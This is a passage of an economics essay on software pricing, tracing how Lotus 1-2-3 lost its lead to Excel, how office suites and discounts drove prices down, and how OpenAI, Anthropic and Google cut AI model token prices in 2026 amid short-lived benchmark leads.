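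| Addition to list price | 1985–87 | 1988–90 | 1991–92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by Lotus | $313 | $118 | $25* |
| Lotus-style menus | −$7* | $117 | $75* |
| Graphical screen | −$100* | $50* | $152 |

The starred figures are not statistically significant at the 5% level. The other figures are also rough, because each column is based on 34 to 52 prices.

The top row shows how much more Lotus could charge than its rivals for a program with the same listed features, which is close to a direct measure of a quality lead. This premium fell from $313 to roughly nothing in about six years. The menus became valuable in the late 1980s, when millions of people had learned them, and lost some of that value once graphical programs arrived.

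Mayo and Young found that quality-adjusted prices fell 10.4% a year after inflation from 1985 to 1992. A program with the features of the 1985 version of 1-2-3 was worth $491 at the start of that period and $228 at the end. Sellers barely changed their list prices, so the fall came from better programs at the same price and from inflation. The 10.4% figure does not include the discounts customers were starting to get.

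### Windows and the loss of the lead

Most PC programs of the 1980s ran on DOS, an operating system with a text screen and typed commands. Microsoft's Windows added menus, a mouse and graphics. Microsoft brought Excel from the Macintosh to Windows PCs in late 1987, when few people used Windows. PC Magazine wrote that Excel "makes 1-2-3 look like a rough draft". Liebowitz and Margolis collected ten years of magazine comparisons and found that 1-2-3 won only one.

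Excel's drawback was speed. In a 1988 test against five other spreadsheets, it had the best features but came last by a wide margin in five of the seven speed tests. Faster PCs and the success of Windows 3.0, released in 1990, removed most of that disadvantage. By 1992, PC World readers ranked Excel above 1-2-3.

Windows also made it easier to leave Lotus. A company that moved its staff from DOS to Windows had to retrain them whichever spreadsheet it chose, so their familiarity with the Lotus menus was less of a reason to stay. Lotus might still have kept these customers with a good Windows program, but it was slow to make one. It had ignored the Macintosh, where Microsoft learned to write graphical software. It worked on several DOS versions at once and on a version for OS/2, an operating system that failed. Its first Windows spreadsheet was essentially a conversion of a DOS program.

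Excel still took about five years to overtake 1-2-3. Liebowitz and Margolis suggest that customers knew rival programs often leapfrogged each other, so it made sense to wait for the next version of their own program. They gave up on 1-2-3 only after Lotus had disappointed them twice.

Word processors followed a similar course. WordPerfect took nearly half of word-processor revenue in 1991, mostly from its DOS version. Microsoft already had a Windows version of Word, while its rivals struggled to produce stable Windows programs, according to Gandal, Markovich and Riordan (2018, *Ain’t it “suite”?*).

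### From $495 to $129

List prices stayed near $500 while the discounts grew. Borland had started the "competitive upgrade" by offering its Quattro Pro spreadsheet for $100 to owners of 1-2-3. Such an offer offsets part of the customer's switching cost, and it lets a seller charge a rival's customers less without cutting its list price. In November 1992, the Los Angeles Times' *Software Companies Brace for Price War* reported that Microsoft would sell Access, its new database program, for $99 for three months. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer Software Prices Tumble Like Computer Hardware* describes the offers of the following June.

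| Product | List price | Offer | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Access, introductory offer | $495 | $99 | 80% |
| Lotus 1-2-3, for owners of an earlier version or a rival's spreadsheet | $495 | $129 | 74% |
| WordPerfect, for owners of any word processor | $495 | $129 | 74% |
| Borland's new database, upgrade | $795 | $139.95 | 82% |
| Borland's database and spreadsheet with WordPerfect | $1,785 | $399.95 | 78% |

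The sellers described these prices as temporary, but Borland extended its 90-day offer by another 90 days. WordPerfect didn't ask for proof that the buyer owned another word processor. Shops had been selling $500 programs for $300 to $400 before the discounts began, so the actual cuts were smaller than those in the last column.

New kinds of customers also pushed prices down. People who had just paid $1,000 for a PC in a department store didn't want to spend $400 on one program. North American software revenue grew 14.1% in 1992 while unit sales grew 36%, so the average unit brought in about 16% less than the year before.

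Liebowitz and Margolis tracked the average price manufacturers received, an average that includes upgrades, bundled copies and copies sold to computer makers. Liebowitz gives these figures in an article for the Independent Institute, the California think tank that published the book.

| Average wholesale price | 1986 | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | $213 | $210 | $177 | | $47 |
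| Word processors | $130 | | | $168 | under $46 |

Word-processor prices rose 29% while WordPerfect led the market, then fell by almost three quarters in five years. The Register's *MS pushes prices down, not up, claims study* (1999) mistakenly reports this rise as a fall from $168 to $130. Spreadsheet prices barely moved for four years, then fell by about 19% a year from 1990 to 1997, before any adjustment for quality. That rate is nearly double the one Mayo and Young found for list prices in the earlier period.

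Nobody could buy Word in a shop for its 1997 average price of $46, as The Register pointed out at the time. The average is low partly because most copies of Word by then were sold as part of Office, and someone had to decide how much of the price of Office to assign to Word. Abel and colleagues had the same difficulty with Microsoft's internal data. Liebowitz's own figures also differ between publications. *A Defective Product* (Liebowitz, 1999) gives the typical spreadsheet price under Lotus as about $150 instead of $210, which would make the fall two thirds instead of more than three quarters.

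### How the suite squeezed sellers of a single program

Microsoft sold the first office suite in 1990, for the Macintosh, and a Windows version followed a year later. Early suites were little more than separate programs in one box. The early 1994 version linked the programs much more closely. Hardcore Software's *Winning With the Suite*, an insider's account of Microsoft's applications business, calls the decision to market the suite that year a big bet.

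A suite hurts a rival that sells only one program, even a good one. Suppose Word and Excel cost $100 each and Office, which includes both, costs $130. Anyone buying Excel can then add Word for $30. If such a customer thinks WordPerfect is worth $20 more than Word, WordPerfect's maker can charge that customer at most $50, even though Word alone costs $100. The maker can avoid this limit only by selling a suite too. Lotus bought a word processor in 1991 to build a suite, and Novell, a networking company, bought both WordPerfect and Borland's spreadsheet in 1994 to sell its own.

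Customers switched quickly from separate programs to suites. Sales of Windows suites grew from 0.6 million in 1992 to 38.8 million in 1998, according to Gandal and colleagues. Over the same years, sales of separate Windows word processors fell from 4.7 million to 2.4 million and sales of separate spreadsheets fell from 3.4 million to 2.0 million, even though the number of PCs running Windows was growing fast.

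Microsoft's rivals gained little from selling their office suites at much lower prices. Dataquest's *Worldwide Office Suite Market Grew 57 Percent in 1995* (1996) reported that Microsoft took 89.4% of suite revenue that year while charging almost twice as much per suite as its rivals. Lotus shipped over 50% more suites than the year before but earned 8.6% less from them, so its average price must have dropped by at least 39%. Novell's quarterly suite revenue fell from $44 million to $12 million during the year. Microsoft had released Windows 95 and a matching version of Office on the same day in August, and its competitors had no matching products ready.

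Gandal and colleagues tried to measure how Office affected profits and buyers. They estimated demand from 62 observations of prices and sales between 1992 and 1998, then simulated the 1995 market twice, first with Word and Excel sold only separately and then with Office also on sale. In the simulations, Lotus sells only a spreadsheet and WordPerfect only a word processor.

| Simulated result per potential customer, 1995 | Without Office | With Office |
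|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's profit | $2.90 | $5.20 |
| Buyers' gain above the price they pay | $4.50 | $6.10 |
| WordPerfect's profit | $0.80 | $0.52 |
| Lotus's profit | $0.60 | $0.38 |

Microsoft's profit rises 79% and the buyers' gain rises 36%, while both rivals lose more than a third of their profit. The cause Gandal and colleagues stress is that people who value a spreadsheet highly also tend to value a word processor highly, so a suite attracts some customers who would otherwise have bought neither.

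In this simulation, Office costs $246, while Word and Excel bought separately cost $233 in total. Buyers still benefit because Office contains extra programs and its parts work together, which Gandal and colleagues value at about $23. Their model therefore supports the view that Office was good for customers, but it does not explain why office software became so cheap.

Gandal and colleagues' estimate of marginal cost is also hard to accept. They estimate that one more copy of Office cost Microsoft $226 to supply in 1995, which gives a Lerner index of only 0.08. Their figure for Word alone is $97, yet two years later the average word processor sold for less than half of that. They attribute these costs to printed manuals, packaging, marketing and free telephone support, and report that their main results hold when they assume lower costs. The underlying estimates are also weak. The effect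 of price on demand could be zero within the margin of error, and in about a tenth of their 500,000 random trials customers bought more when the price went up. They dropped those trials, and in nearly all of the rest the suite left buyers better off.

### Did Microsoft bring prices down?

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that it did. Prices were flat or rising under Lotus and WordPerfect and began to fall around 1991, when Microsoft was taking over. To check whether all software was getting cheaper anyway, they compared 14 categories from 1988 to 1995. Average prices fell about 60% where Microsoft competed and about 15% where it did not. (Liebowitz's articles from 1999 count 15 categories and put the larger fall at 65%.)

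Desktop publishing looks like a cleaner test of Microsoft's effect on prices. Microsoft entered the consumer end of that market in 1991 and had 60% of it a year later. Its wholesale price then fell from $120 in 1992 to $60 in 1996. Microsoft had no professional product, and the average price in the professional market rose from $372 to $452.

When Microsoft had about 70% of the Macintosh market for spreadsheets and word processors, it had about 10% of the PC market, yet it charged roughly 25% less for the same programs on the Macintosh. A company exploiting a dominant position would be expected to charge more where its share was larger. Apple owned the Macintosh operating system, so control of Windows can't explain Microsoft's success there.

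The category comparison is weaker than it looks because Microsoft chose which markets to enter, and it would naturally choose big ones with high prices, where other companies were also arriving. In word processors and spreadsheets, two of the categories where Microsoft competed, Borland, Lotus and WordPerfect were also discounting. Dataquest's figures for 1995 show that Microsoft's rivals charged less than it did. Microsoft started a round of price cuts in 1996, but according to Gandal and colleagues it was reacting to the modest success of the Lotus and WordPerfect suites.

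The evidence fits a simpler account, in which Windows made customers more willing to switch products and prices fell as several companies competed for them. Microsoft was one of those companies and eventually won. This account also explains why PC software prices were high in the late 1980s. A small seller gains little by undercutting a leader whose customers won't switch, and Microsoft priced Excel close to 1-2-3.

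The Consumer Federation of America made a different charge in January 1999, saying that Microsoft had overcharged customers by $10 billion. *Microsoft accused of hidden price rises* (Dejevsky, 1999) explains the figure as $35 to $45 on each of 250 million computers. It covers Windows and DOS, not Word or Excel, though both sides went on to argue as if it applied to those programs too.

Liebowitz replied that the federation had compared the price of Windows 3.0 alone, which needed DOS to run, with that of Windows 98, which included DOS. He checked magazine advertisements and found that DOS and Windows 3.0 together cost $163 in late 1990, while the full version of Windows 98 cost $169 and the upgrade $85. He also rightly objected that the federation had compared quality-adjusted price falls for other companies' software with unadjusted prices for Microsoft's. By one count, WordPerfect cost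 $277 in 1984 and $276 in 1993, even though its quality-adjusted price had fallen steeply.

His own comparison has a gap too, because most people got Windows with a new PC and never paid the retail price. *Competitive Processes, Anticompetitive Practices And Consumer Harm In The Software Industry*, a later court filing on behalf of the federation and other consumer groups, cites a trial exhibit in which the average price computer makers paid for a preinstalled operating system rose from $19 in 1990 to over $49 in 1996. Some of that rise must reflect the move from plain DOS to Windows, so each side was partly right, though neither had measured the price well.

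The filing contains two pieces of evidence about office software, both taken from a book on the company. In April 1991, Microsoft's Steve Ballmer met the head of Vobis, a large German computer maker, and discussed adding Word and Excel to a deal for DOS and Windows. Bill Gates worried in an internal message that Novell's suite could become "a serious contender" and force Microsoft to cut its Office prices. The Vobis meeting supports the charge that Microsoft used its operating system to sell its applications, though it doesn't show how many sales Microsoft won that way. The Gates message shows that he expected competition to lower the price of Office and a lack of competition to keep it high.

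Hall, Royer and Van Audenrode (2003), in *Potential Competition and the Prices of Network Goods*, argued that even a company without serious rivals has to fear new ones. In their model, people prefer software that others already know how to use, so a low price now gives Microsoft more users and leaves less revenue for a later newcomer. They added the price of Windows to the price of Office multiplied by the share of Windows buyers who also bought Office. With no threat of entry, Microsoft would charge $354 for this combination. A price of $143, roughly the actual price in 2002, would keep a newcomer out.

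The match between $143 and the actual price is weaker evidence for the model than it appears, because Hall and colleagues used Microsoft's actual prices to estimate the cost of entry. They assumed that the threat of entry set the price, calculated what a newcomer could earn at that price, and took the result, $38 billion, as the cost of building, marketing and supporting a rival system. If entry cost $30 billion, the model would predict a lower price than Microsoft charged.

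Microsoft had financial ties to much of this research. Los Angeles Times' *Pro-Microsoft Ads Were Funded by Software Giant* (1999) reported that the company gave the Independent Institute about $160,000, or 8% of its $2 million budget, and paid most of the cost of newspaper advertisements in which 240 economists criticised the antitrust case. The institute's president replied in a letter, Los Angeles Times' *Nothing Underhanded About Microsoft Support* (1999), that the support was general, that the institute never tells its researchers who funds it, and that work on the book began around 1990. Robert Hall first advised the Justice Department on Microsoft and later testified for the company on damages. Microsoft also sponsored the early work by Abel and colleagues. The consumer groups were campaigning for tougher penalties.

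Gandal and colleagues name no funder in their acknowledgements. They took their quality ratings from Liebowitz and Margolis's book and used it to fill in some missing prices, so their study is not a fully independent check.

### Why software did not fall to $10

In 1993 Kevin O'Leary, the president of SoftKey, which sold cheap programs, told The Christian Science Monitor that "the price of software in two years will be under $10". His reason was that a program that sold for $200 cost about $5 to make. SoftKey had already cut its price for a program from $39.95 in 1988 to $14.95 in 1992 and $5.99 in 1993. An investment banker quoted in the same article thought buyers already considered word processors "more or less a commodity".

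Clayton Christensen, of Harvard Business School, gave the best-known general version of this idea in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). He argued that in many industries, products improve faster than customers' needs grow. Customers will pay more for a better product until several products do enough for them. After that, extra performance is worth little to them, and they start to choose by reliability, then convenience, and finally price. In the two-seller example, the leader's quality lead shrinks even if its product stays just as far ahead on features, because buyers no longer care about the extra features.

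By 1992, programs costing $50 to $75 could do many of the jobs that had once required a $500 program. Companies sold 78 office programs or suites for every 100 copies of Windows in 1992, but only 48 in 1998. Gandal and colleagues suggest that the simple word processor included with Windows was enough for some people, though piracy and the reuse of old copies may also explain the drop. In a 2001 review they cite, the Microsoft and Lotus suites each scored 7.75 out of 10 and WordPerfect's scored 7.5, leaving out the rating for how well the programs worked together.

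Buyers didn't pick the cheapest suite, although Christensen's last stage predicts that they would. Microsoft's suite was rated much higher for how well its programs worked together, and companies whose customers and suppliers used Word had good reason to use it too. A seller with such advantages can charge for them long after every product's features are good enough.

O'Leary's forecast was far too low for office software. Dividing Dataquest's 1995 revenue figure by the 13 million suites that Gandal and colleagues count gives about $233 a suite. In 1997 the average spreadsheet price was still $47, more than four times what O'Leary forecast. Bertrand's result requires two sellers with equivalent products, but by the last quarter of 1995 Microsoft had 91% of suite revenue.

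Prices then fell more slowly, and Microsoft kept most of what customers paid. Abel and colleagues' index for Office fell by about a third in the eight years to 2001, far less than average prices for spreadsheets and word processors had fallen by 1997. In the quarter to September 2002, the division that sold Office earned an operating profit of about $1.9 billion on revenue of about $2.4 billion.

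In the 2010s Microsoft moved customers from buying a copy of Office to renting one. From January 2013 households could subscribe for $99.99 a year. In January 2025 Microsoft raised the price of that plan, by then called Microsoft 365 Family, to $129.99 and added AI features. The 30% increase over twelve years was less than inflation, and subscribers also got online storage and every new version. The price of the plan for a single person rose 43%, from $69.99 to $99.99.

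Large companies have paid more too. Microsoft 365 E3, a business plan that combines Office with Windows, email and security, went from $32 to $36 per user per month in March 2022. In December 2025, Microsoft announced that the price would rise to $39 in July 2026. That is $468 a year per user, close to the $495 that Lotus charged in 1983 for a permanent copy of its spreadsheet.

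## Short-lived leads and the AI price cuts of 2026

Lotus 1-2-3 led the PC spreadsheet market for most of a decade, and Excel needed about five years to overtake it. The leading AI model usually keeps its place for a few months, and in the autumn of 2026 some leads lasted only weeks. Between July and November, OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices on models of every size. The cuts were deepest for small models, which customers can replace most easily.

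### How long a model stays in front

In Demirer and colleagues' record of benchmark scores, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each held first place for about a year. From April 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and then Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro briefly took the lead. OpenAI's o1 was as big an advance as GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the lead then changed hands more often and by smaller margins.

Customers switched just as quickly. Anthropic's share of tokens on OpenRouter peaked at 50% in early 2025. Google then overtook it with Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, reaching just above 40% by mid-year. In late August, Elon Musk's xAI took customers from both with a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, and for a time held the largest share. The ten models that handled about 60% of tokens in December 2025 had handled about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February.

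Almost all of this turnover at the top came from established firms overtaking one another. The number of companies selling closed models on OpenRouter stayed at ten from April to December 2025.

Leads were even shorter in late 2026. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, a score of 174, five points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate a five-point lead would have lasted about four months. Eight days after the release, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2.

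The top-ranked model on the Artificial Analysis index also changed repeatedly. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first after its release on 22 September, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). On 28 October, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, although only selected customers could use it. By 18 November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon was third.

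The two indexes also ranked the leading models differently. In October, GPT-6 Astra held Epoch's record, while Artificial Analysis scored it five points below Opus 5.5. Buyers are unlikely to pay much extra for the leading model when another test puts a different one ahead.

### Six months of price cuts

Some prices rose shortly before they were cut. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026 at $5 for input and $30 for output, roughly double the GPT-5.4 rate, according to Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026). Anthropic priced its Opus models at $5 and $25 in November 2025 (*Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*) and kept that price for the next four versions.

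The table tracks prices per million tokens from June. The last column uses the token mix from the earlier caching example (95% cached input, 4% new input and 1% output) and excludes storage charges.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Cost of a million tokens for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $1 | $50 | $1.85 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $0.50 | $30 | $0.98 |
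| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 | $0.10 | $6 | $0.20 |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | $0.37 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $0.50 | $25 | $0.93 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, after cut | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 | $0.04 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, after cut | $4 | $0.40 | $20 | $0.74 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $0.25 | $50 | $1.14 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1 | $50 | $1.85 |
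| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $0.55 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | $0.37 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.02 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $0.28 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $0.91 |

Woolf collected most of these prices. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026) gives the same input and output prices for the July cut to Luna, and its *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* gives the same ones for Astra, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic confirms the input and output prices of Opus 5.5.

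Two of the prices began as temporary offers. Anthropic had planned to raise the price of Sonnet 5 after its launch, but on 10 August it made the launch price permanent. OpenAI's August price cut for GPT-5.6 Sol was a promotion guaranteed only until 21 November, according to the OpenAI developer forum post *Sol now costs over 20% less*. Well before that date, OpenAI was selling a better model, GPT-6.1 Sol, for half as much. Borland's 90-day offer of 1993 also continued past its deadline.

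OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 with Sol, and the price fell from $5 for input and $30 for output in April to $2 and $10 in September. Sol's September prices were only about 20% lower for input and about a third lower for output than those of GPT-5.4, which cost roughly half as much as GPT-5.5. Measuring from April therefore counts the reversal of a recent price increase as erosion.

In November the largest models became cheaper too. Fable 5.2 launched at $8 for input, 20% less than Fable 5.1, and GPT-6.2 Astra cost the same. Gemini 4 Neon arrived on 18 November, and Artificial Analysis found that it performed about as well as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as a coding agent, at around half the cost per task. Google also planned to raise the introductory rates for an earlier model, Gemini 4 Argon, to $4 and $20 on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings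 at 40%* (2026).

### Telling the explanations apart

A seller might cut its price to match a rival, to pass on lower costs, or to win customers by selling at a loss. A seller that is only passing on lower costs should cut its price by no more than its costs fell, whatever its rivals do. A seller that is matching a rival should bring its price near the rival's, either after the rival's move or in anticipation of it, and make the deepest cuts on the products that customers can most easily replace. A seller that is trying to win customers at a loss charges less than its computing costs and normally plans to raise the price later.

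The best evidence would be the cost of serving each model before and after each price cut. No seller publishes those costs, but OpenAI came close to doing so in July.

### Why an 80% cut was more than a cost saving

OpenAI said its July cuts passed on efficiency gains. It said that work on the software that runs the model had helped cut the cost of serving it by 20%, and that separate experiments had made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If the two gains are independent, the cost per token falls to 0.80 ÷ 1.15, or about 70% of its earlier level, a saving too small to explain an 80% price cut.

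The figures also appear to describe Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, whose price did not change that day. Instead, OpenAI offered Sol customers a faster service at twice the price. It cut the price of Terra, the middle model, by 20% and the price of Luna by 80%. OpenAI may have made much larger savings on Luna, but it didn't report any. It also said that GPT-5.6 models complete tasks more directly. Using fewer tokens makes a model cheaper per task, but it gives the seller no reason to lower the price per token.

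OpenAI cut Luna's price three weeks after introducing GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenAI attributed the new price to "years of improvements", but it must already have made most of them when it set the old price.

A cut this deep also would not have made sense without rivals. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the short-run price elasticity of demand for a model from a particular provider is just above one. Suppose it is 1.1, and that Luna originally cost OpenAI $20 to serve for every $100 of sales. After an 80% price cut, customers would use nearly six times as many tokens, and OpenAI's revenue would rise to about $117. Even with a 30% lower cost per token, serving those customers would cost about $82, so profit would fall from $80 to about $35. The estimate comes from 2025 and covers only customers' short-term reactions, so the cut may look better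 over several years, but a seller with no competitor would have had little reason to hurry.

Lower costs explain more of Anthropic's September cut. Anthropic linked the price of Opus 5.5 to its lower compute needs, and the prices of input, output and cache writes all fell by 20%, as a single saving in compute would produce. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that the price of cache reads fell by 60%. That larger cut must reflect either a saving specific to caching or a smaller markup.

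OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the prices of GPT-6 Sol and Luna, crediting better inference and caching (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Outsiders cannot check the claim, because this time OpenAI was pricing new models, which may be smaller or more efficient than the old ones.

### Cuts that answered a rival

PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026) cites a June Reuters report that OpenAI was considering large price cuts because it expected Anthropic to do the same. This was before OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, and weeks before it described the efficiency gains that it later gave as the reason for cutting prices. It still launched GPT-5.6 Sol at the GPT-5.5 price.

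The prices also suggest that the companies were watching each other. Opus 5.5 went on sale on 22 September at $4 for input and $20 for output, the same as the promotional price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison recorded that OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at half that price about an hour later. OpenAI must have built the model earlier, but it could have changed the price within minutes. xAI had launched Grok 4.7 the day before at $2 for input, the same as GPT-6 Sol.

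A week later, OpenAI cut the price that matters most to agents, the one for cached input. GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol, which according to Woolf had performed poorly. The new model kept the same input and output prices but halved the cached price to $0.10, or 5% of the price of new input, the same ratio as for Opus 5.5. Woolf describes the sequence as tit-for-tat between the two companies.

Small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta converged on the same input price. In September Anthropic's cheapest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, cost $1 per million input tokens, ten times as much as GPT-6 Luna, and Willison wondered whether its successor could compete. By November Haiku 5.5 cost $0.10, matching the cheapest models from OpenAI and Meta. In Bertrand's model, interchangeable products also sell at the same price, but that price equals cost.

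Competitors did not match every cut. Anthropic cut the price of cached input on its largest model by 75% on 1 September. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with cached input at $1, four times Anthropic's new price, and had not changed its price by the end of the month. On the agent mix in the table, Astra cost 63% more than Fable 5.1.

OpenAI's executives have discussed price competition more openly than its product announcements have. eWeek's *OpenAI Responds to AI Cost Pressure With Deep GPT-5.6 Price Cuts* quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive, calling the July changes "major price cuts". Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told a Goldman Sachs conference in September that Luna was now cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models, according to Roytburg. OpenAI's chart, which Woolf reproduces, shows that Luna at its old price would have been a worse buy than DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

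Friar also said she would love "to get us away from token-counting" and have business customers pay only for completed work. Customers would then find it harder to compare sellers, because there would be no rate per million tokens. The seller would also keep the saving whenever its model needed fewer tokens to finish a job.

Outside observers mostly attribute the cuts to competition and customers' resistance to high bills. Kharazian, Ramp's economist, told Roytburg that the labs had been forced to cut prices, and that OpenAI was gaining a larger share of tokens by charging less. He also said companies were setting cheaper models as the default for their employees. Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra* interprets the July cuts as a sign that businesses would not keep paying inflated prices for tokens. Even a monopolist would have to respond to such resistance,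 but its customers would have fewer alternatives.

### Were any tokens sold at a loss?

Whether Luna's new price covers its cost depends on how profitable the old price was. The table uses an old price of $1 and an assumed 30% fall in cost per token, which OpenAI's two figures imply if they apply to Luna.

| Gross margin at the old price | Old cost | New cost | New price | Gross margin at the new price |
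|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0.40 | $0.28 | $0.20 | a loss of $0.08 |
| 70% | $0.30 | $0.21 | $0.20 | a loss of $0.01 |
| 80% | $0.20 | $0.14 | $0.20 | 30% |
| 90% | $0.10 | $0.07 | $0.20 | 65% |

Luna's new price would break even if its old margin had been about 71%. The Information had reported that OpenAI's margin on paying users was about 70% in October 2025, so if Luna was typical, the new price roughly covered its cost. A loss is less likely because Luna was probably more profitable than average. It was a small model priced at $1 when DeepSeek charged $0.14 for one of its own. Two months later OpenAI launched GPT-6 Luna at half the July price for input and less than half for output, so either the new model was much cheaper to run or the July price had left room for another cut.

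Sellers that take losses to win customers usually plan to raise prices later, but few of these prices rose. Anthropic cancelled its planned increase for Sonnet 5, and OpenAI undercut its own promotional price. Google's planned increase fits the pattern better, although a company can make an introductory offer without losing money.

A chip shortage also makes selling at a loss less attractive. Anthropic was renting short-term capacity at a premium during the third quarter, so it would have needed expensive chips to serve any extra customers it won by pricing below cost, and would have done better to turn them away.

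Subscriptions are more likely to lose money. The cost-tracking firm Finout estimated that heavy users of Anthropic's $200-a-month coding plan could consume $600 to $1,500 of computing at metered prices, according to PYMNTS. At a gross margin of 70%, that usage would cost Anthropic $180 to $450 a month to supply. At 50%, it would cost $300 to $750, and every such user would be unprofitable. The plan could still be profitable overall if enough subscribers used much less than they paid for.

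OpenAI's July cuts also benefited subscribers. The company kept plan prices and quotas the same but reduced the credits that Terra and Luna used, so subscribers could do more work for the same monthly fee.

### Why the largest models kept more of their price

The fall in input prices between mid-2026 and November depended heavily on the size of the model.

| Size and seller | Earlier model | Later model | Fall in input price |
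|---|---|---|---|
| Small, OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna, $1 | GPT-6 Luna, $0.10 | 90% |
| Small, Anthropic | Haiku 4.5, $1 | Haiku 5.5, $0.10 | 90% |
| Middle, OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, $5 | GPT-6.1 Sol, $2 | 60% |
| Middle, Anthropic | Opus 5, $5 | Opus 5.5, $4 | 20% |
| Largest, OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, $10 | GPT-6.2 Astra, $8 | 20% |
| Largest, Anthropic | Fable 5, $10 | Fable 5.2, $8 | 20% |

Most customers don't need the largest models. In December 2025, only a tenth of the tokens on OpenRouter went to models scoring above about 60 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, when the best model scored over 70. So a price cut on a model for everyday work can win far more business, from far more rivals, than one on a top model. OpenAI estimates that Luna matches the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task.

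The largest models often face a different kind of competitor, the next model down from the same company. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* describes Opus 5, which arrived about six weeks after Fable 5, as coming close to its performance at half the price. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1 and said in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the two performed at the same level on most work. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol 26 days after Astra and advertised it as nearly as good at a fifth of the input and output price.

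A company has good reason to undercut its own flagship if a rival is about to do so. If Anthropic had held back Opus 5.5 to protect Fable 5.1, customers looking for a cheaper model could have gone to OpenAI a week later.

Fable still cost more than Opus, but the premium shrank. On the agent mix, a million tokens cost $0.93 more on Fable 5 than on Opus 5 in July, and $0.36 more on Fable 5.2 than on Opus 5.5 in November. The gap in list price for input narrowed only from $5 to $4, and Anthropic gave up most of the premium through the price of cached input.

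Some customers keep paying for the largest models because those models have bigger leads on particular kinds of work than on a general index. Willison quotes Artificial Analysis as placing Astra beside GPT-5.6 Sol in overall intelligence, though Astra costs two and a half times as much. On security tests, however, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench to Sol's 78.5%, and 99.2% to Sol's 68.7% on a test of reverse engineering within four attempts. A security team might gladly pay $10 for that difference, but a company summarising emails would not benefit from it.

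Scarce chips may also have kept these prices up. A large model uses more computing per token, so a deep price cut might attract more work than the seller could serve.

A price premium is worth much less to a seller when it lasts only weeks. Fable 5.1 cost $6 more for input than the Opus model that came out three weeks later and matched it on most work. If sales were the same every week, charging an extra $6 for three weeks would bring in about as much as charging an extra $0.35 for a year.

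## Free substitutes in software and in AI

OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other and with models that anyone can download for free. Software companies have faced free rivals since the 1990s. The price of Netscape's browser fell to zero within a few years, while Oracle was still raising the list price of its database after more than a decade of free competition. The outcomes differed mostly because of what it cost customers to use the free product.

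### What a free product costs to use

A company that downloads a free database still has to pay for a server to run it on and for people to install it, repair it and answer questions about it. Suppose the free database costs $12,000 a year to run because the company needs a part-time specialist. A paid one costs $6,000 before the licence because the seller's staff do part of that work. If the two do the same job, the seller can charge up to $6,000 a year for the licence. In general,

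highest licence price = running cost of the free product − running cost of the paid product + quality lead

The limit on the paid product's price falls when the free product becomes easier to run. If a cloud company offers to run the free database for $8,000 a year, the paid product's licence can't cost more than $2,000. The limit also varies between customers. A firm with its own engineers may run the free database for $7,000, so it will be among the first to leave the paid product.

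*The Reaction of Financial Markets* (Taboga, 2026) describes the spread of open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read, change and copy) in similar terms. Firms with engineers, heavy usage or a need to inspect the code adopted the free programs. Most other buyers wanted a finished system with training and support.

### Why companies give software away

Free programs still cost money to write. Some programmers contribute because they need the program themselves or want to build a reputation, according to research reviewed in *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006). Companies often contribute to lower the price of a complement, a product that customers use together with the one the company sells.

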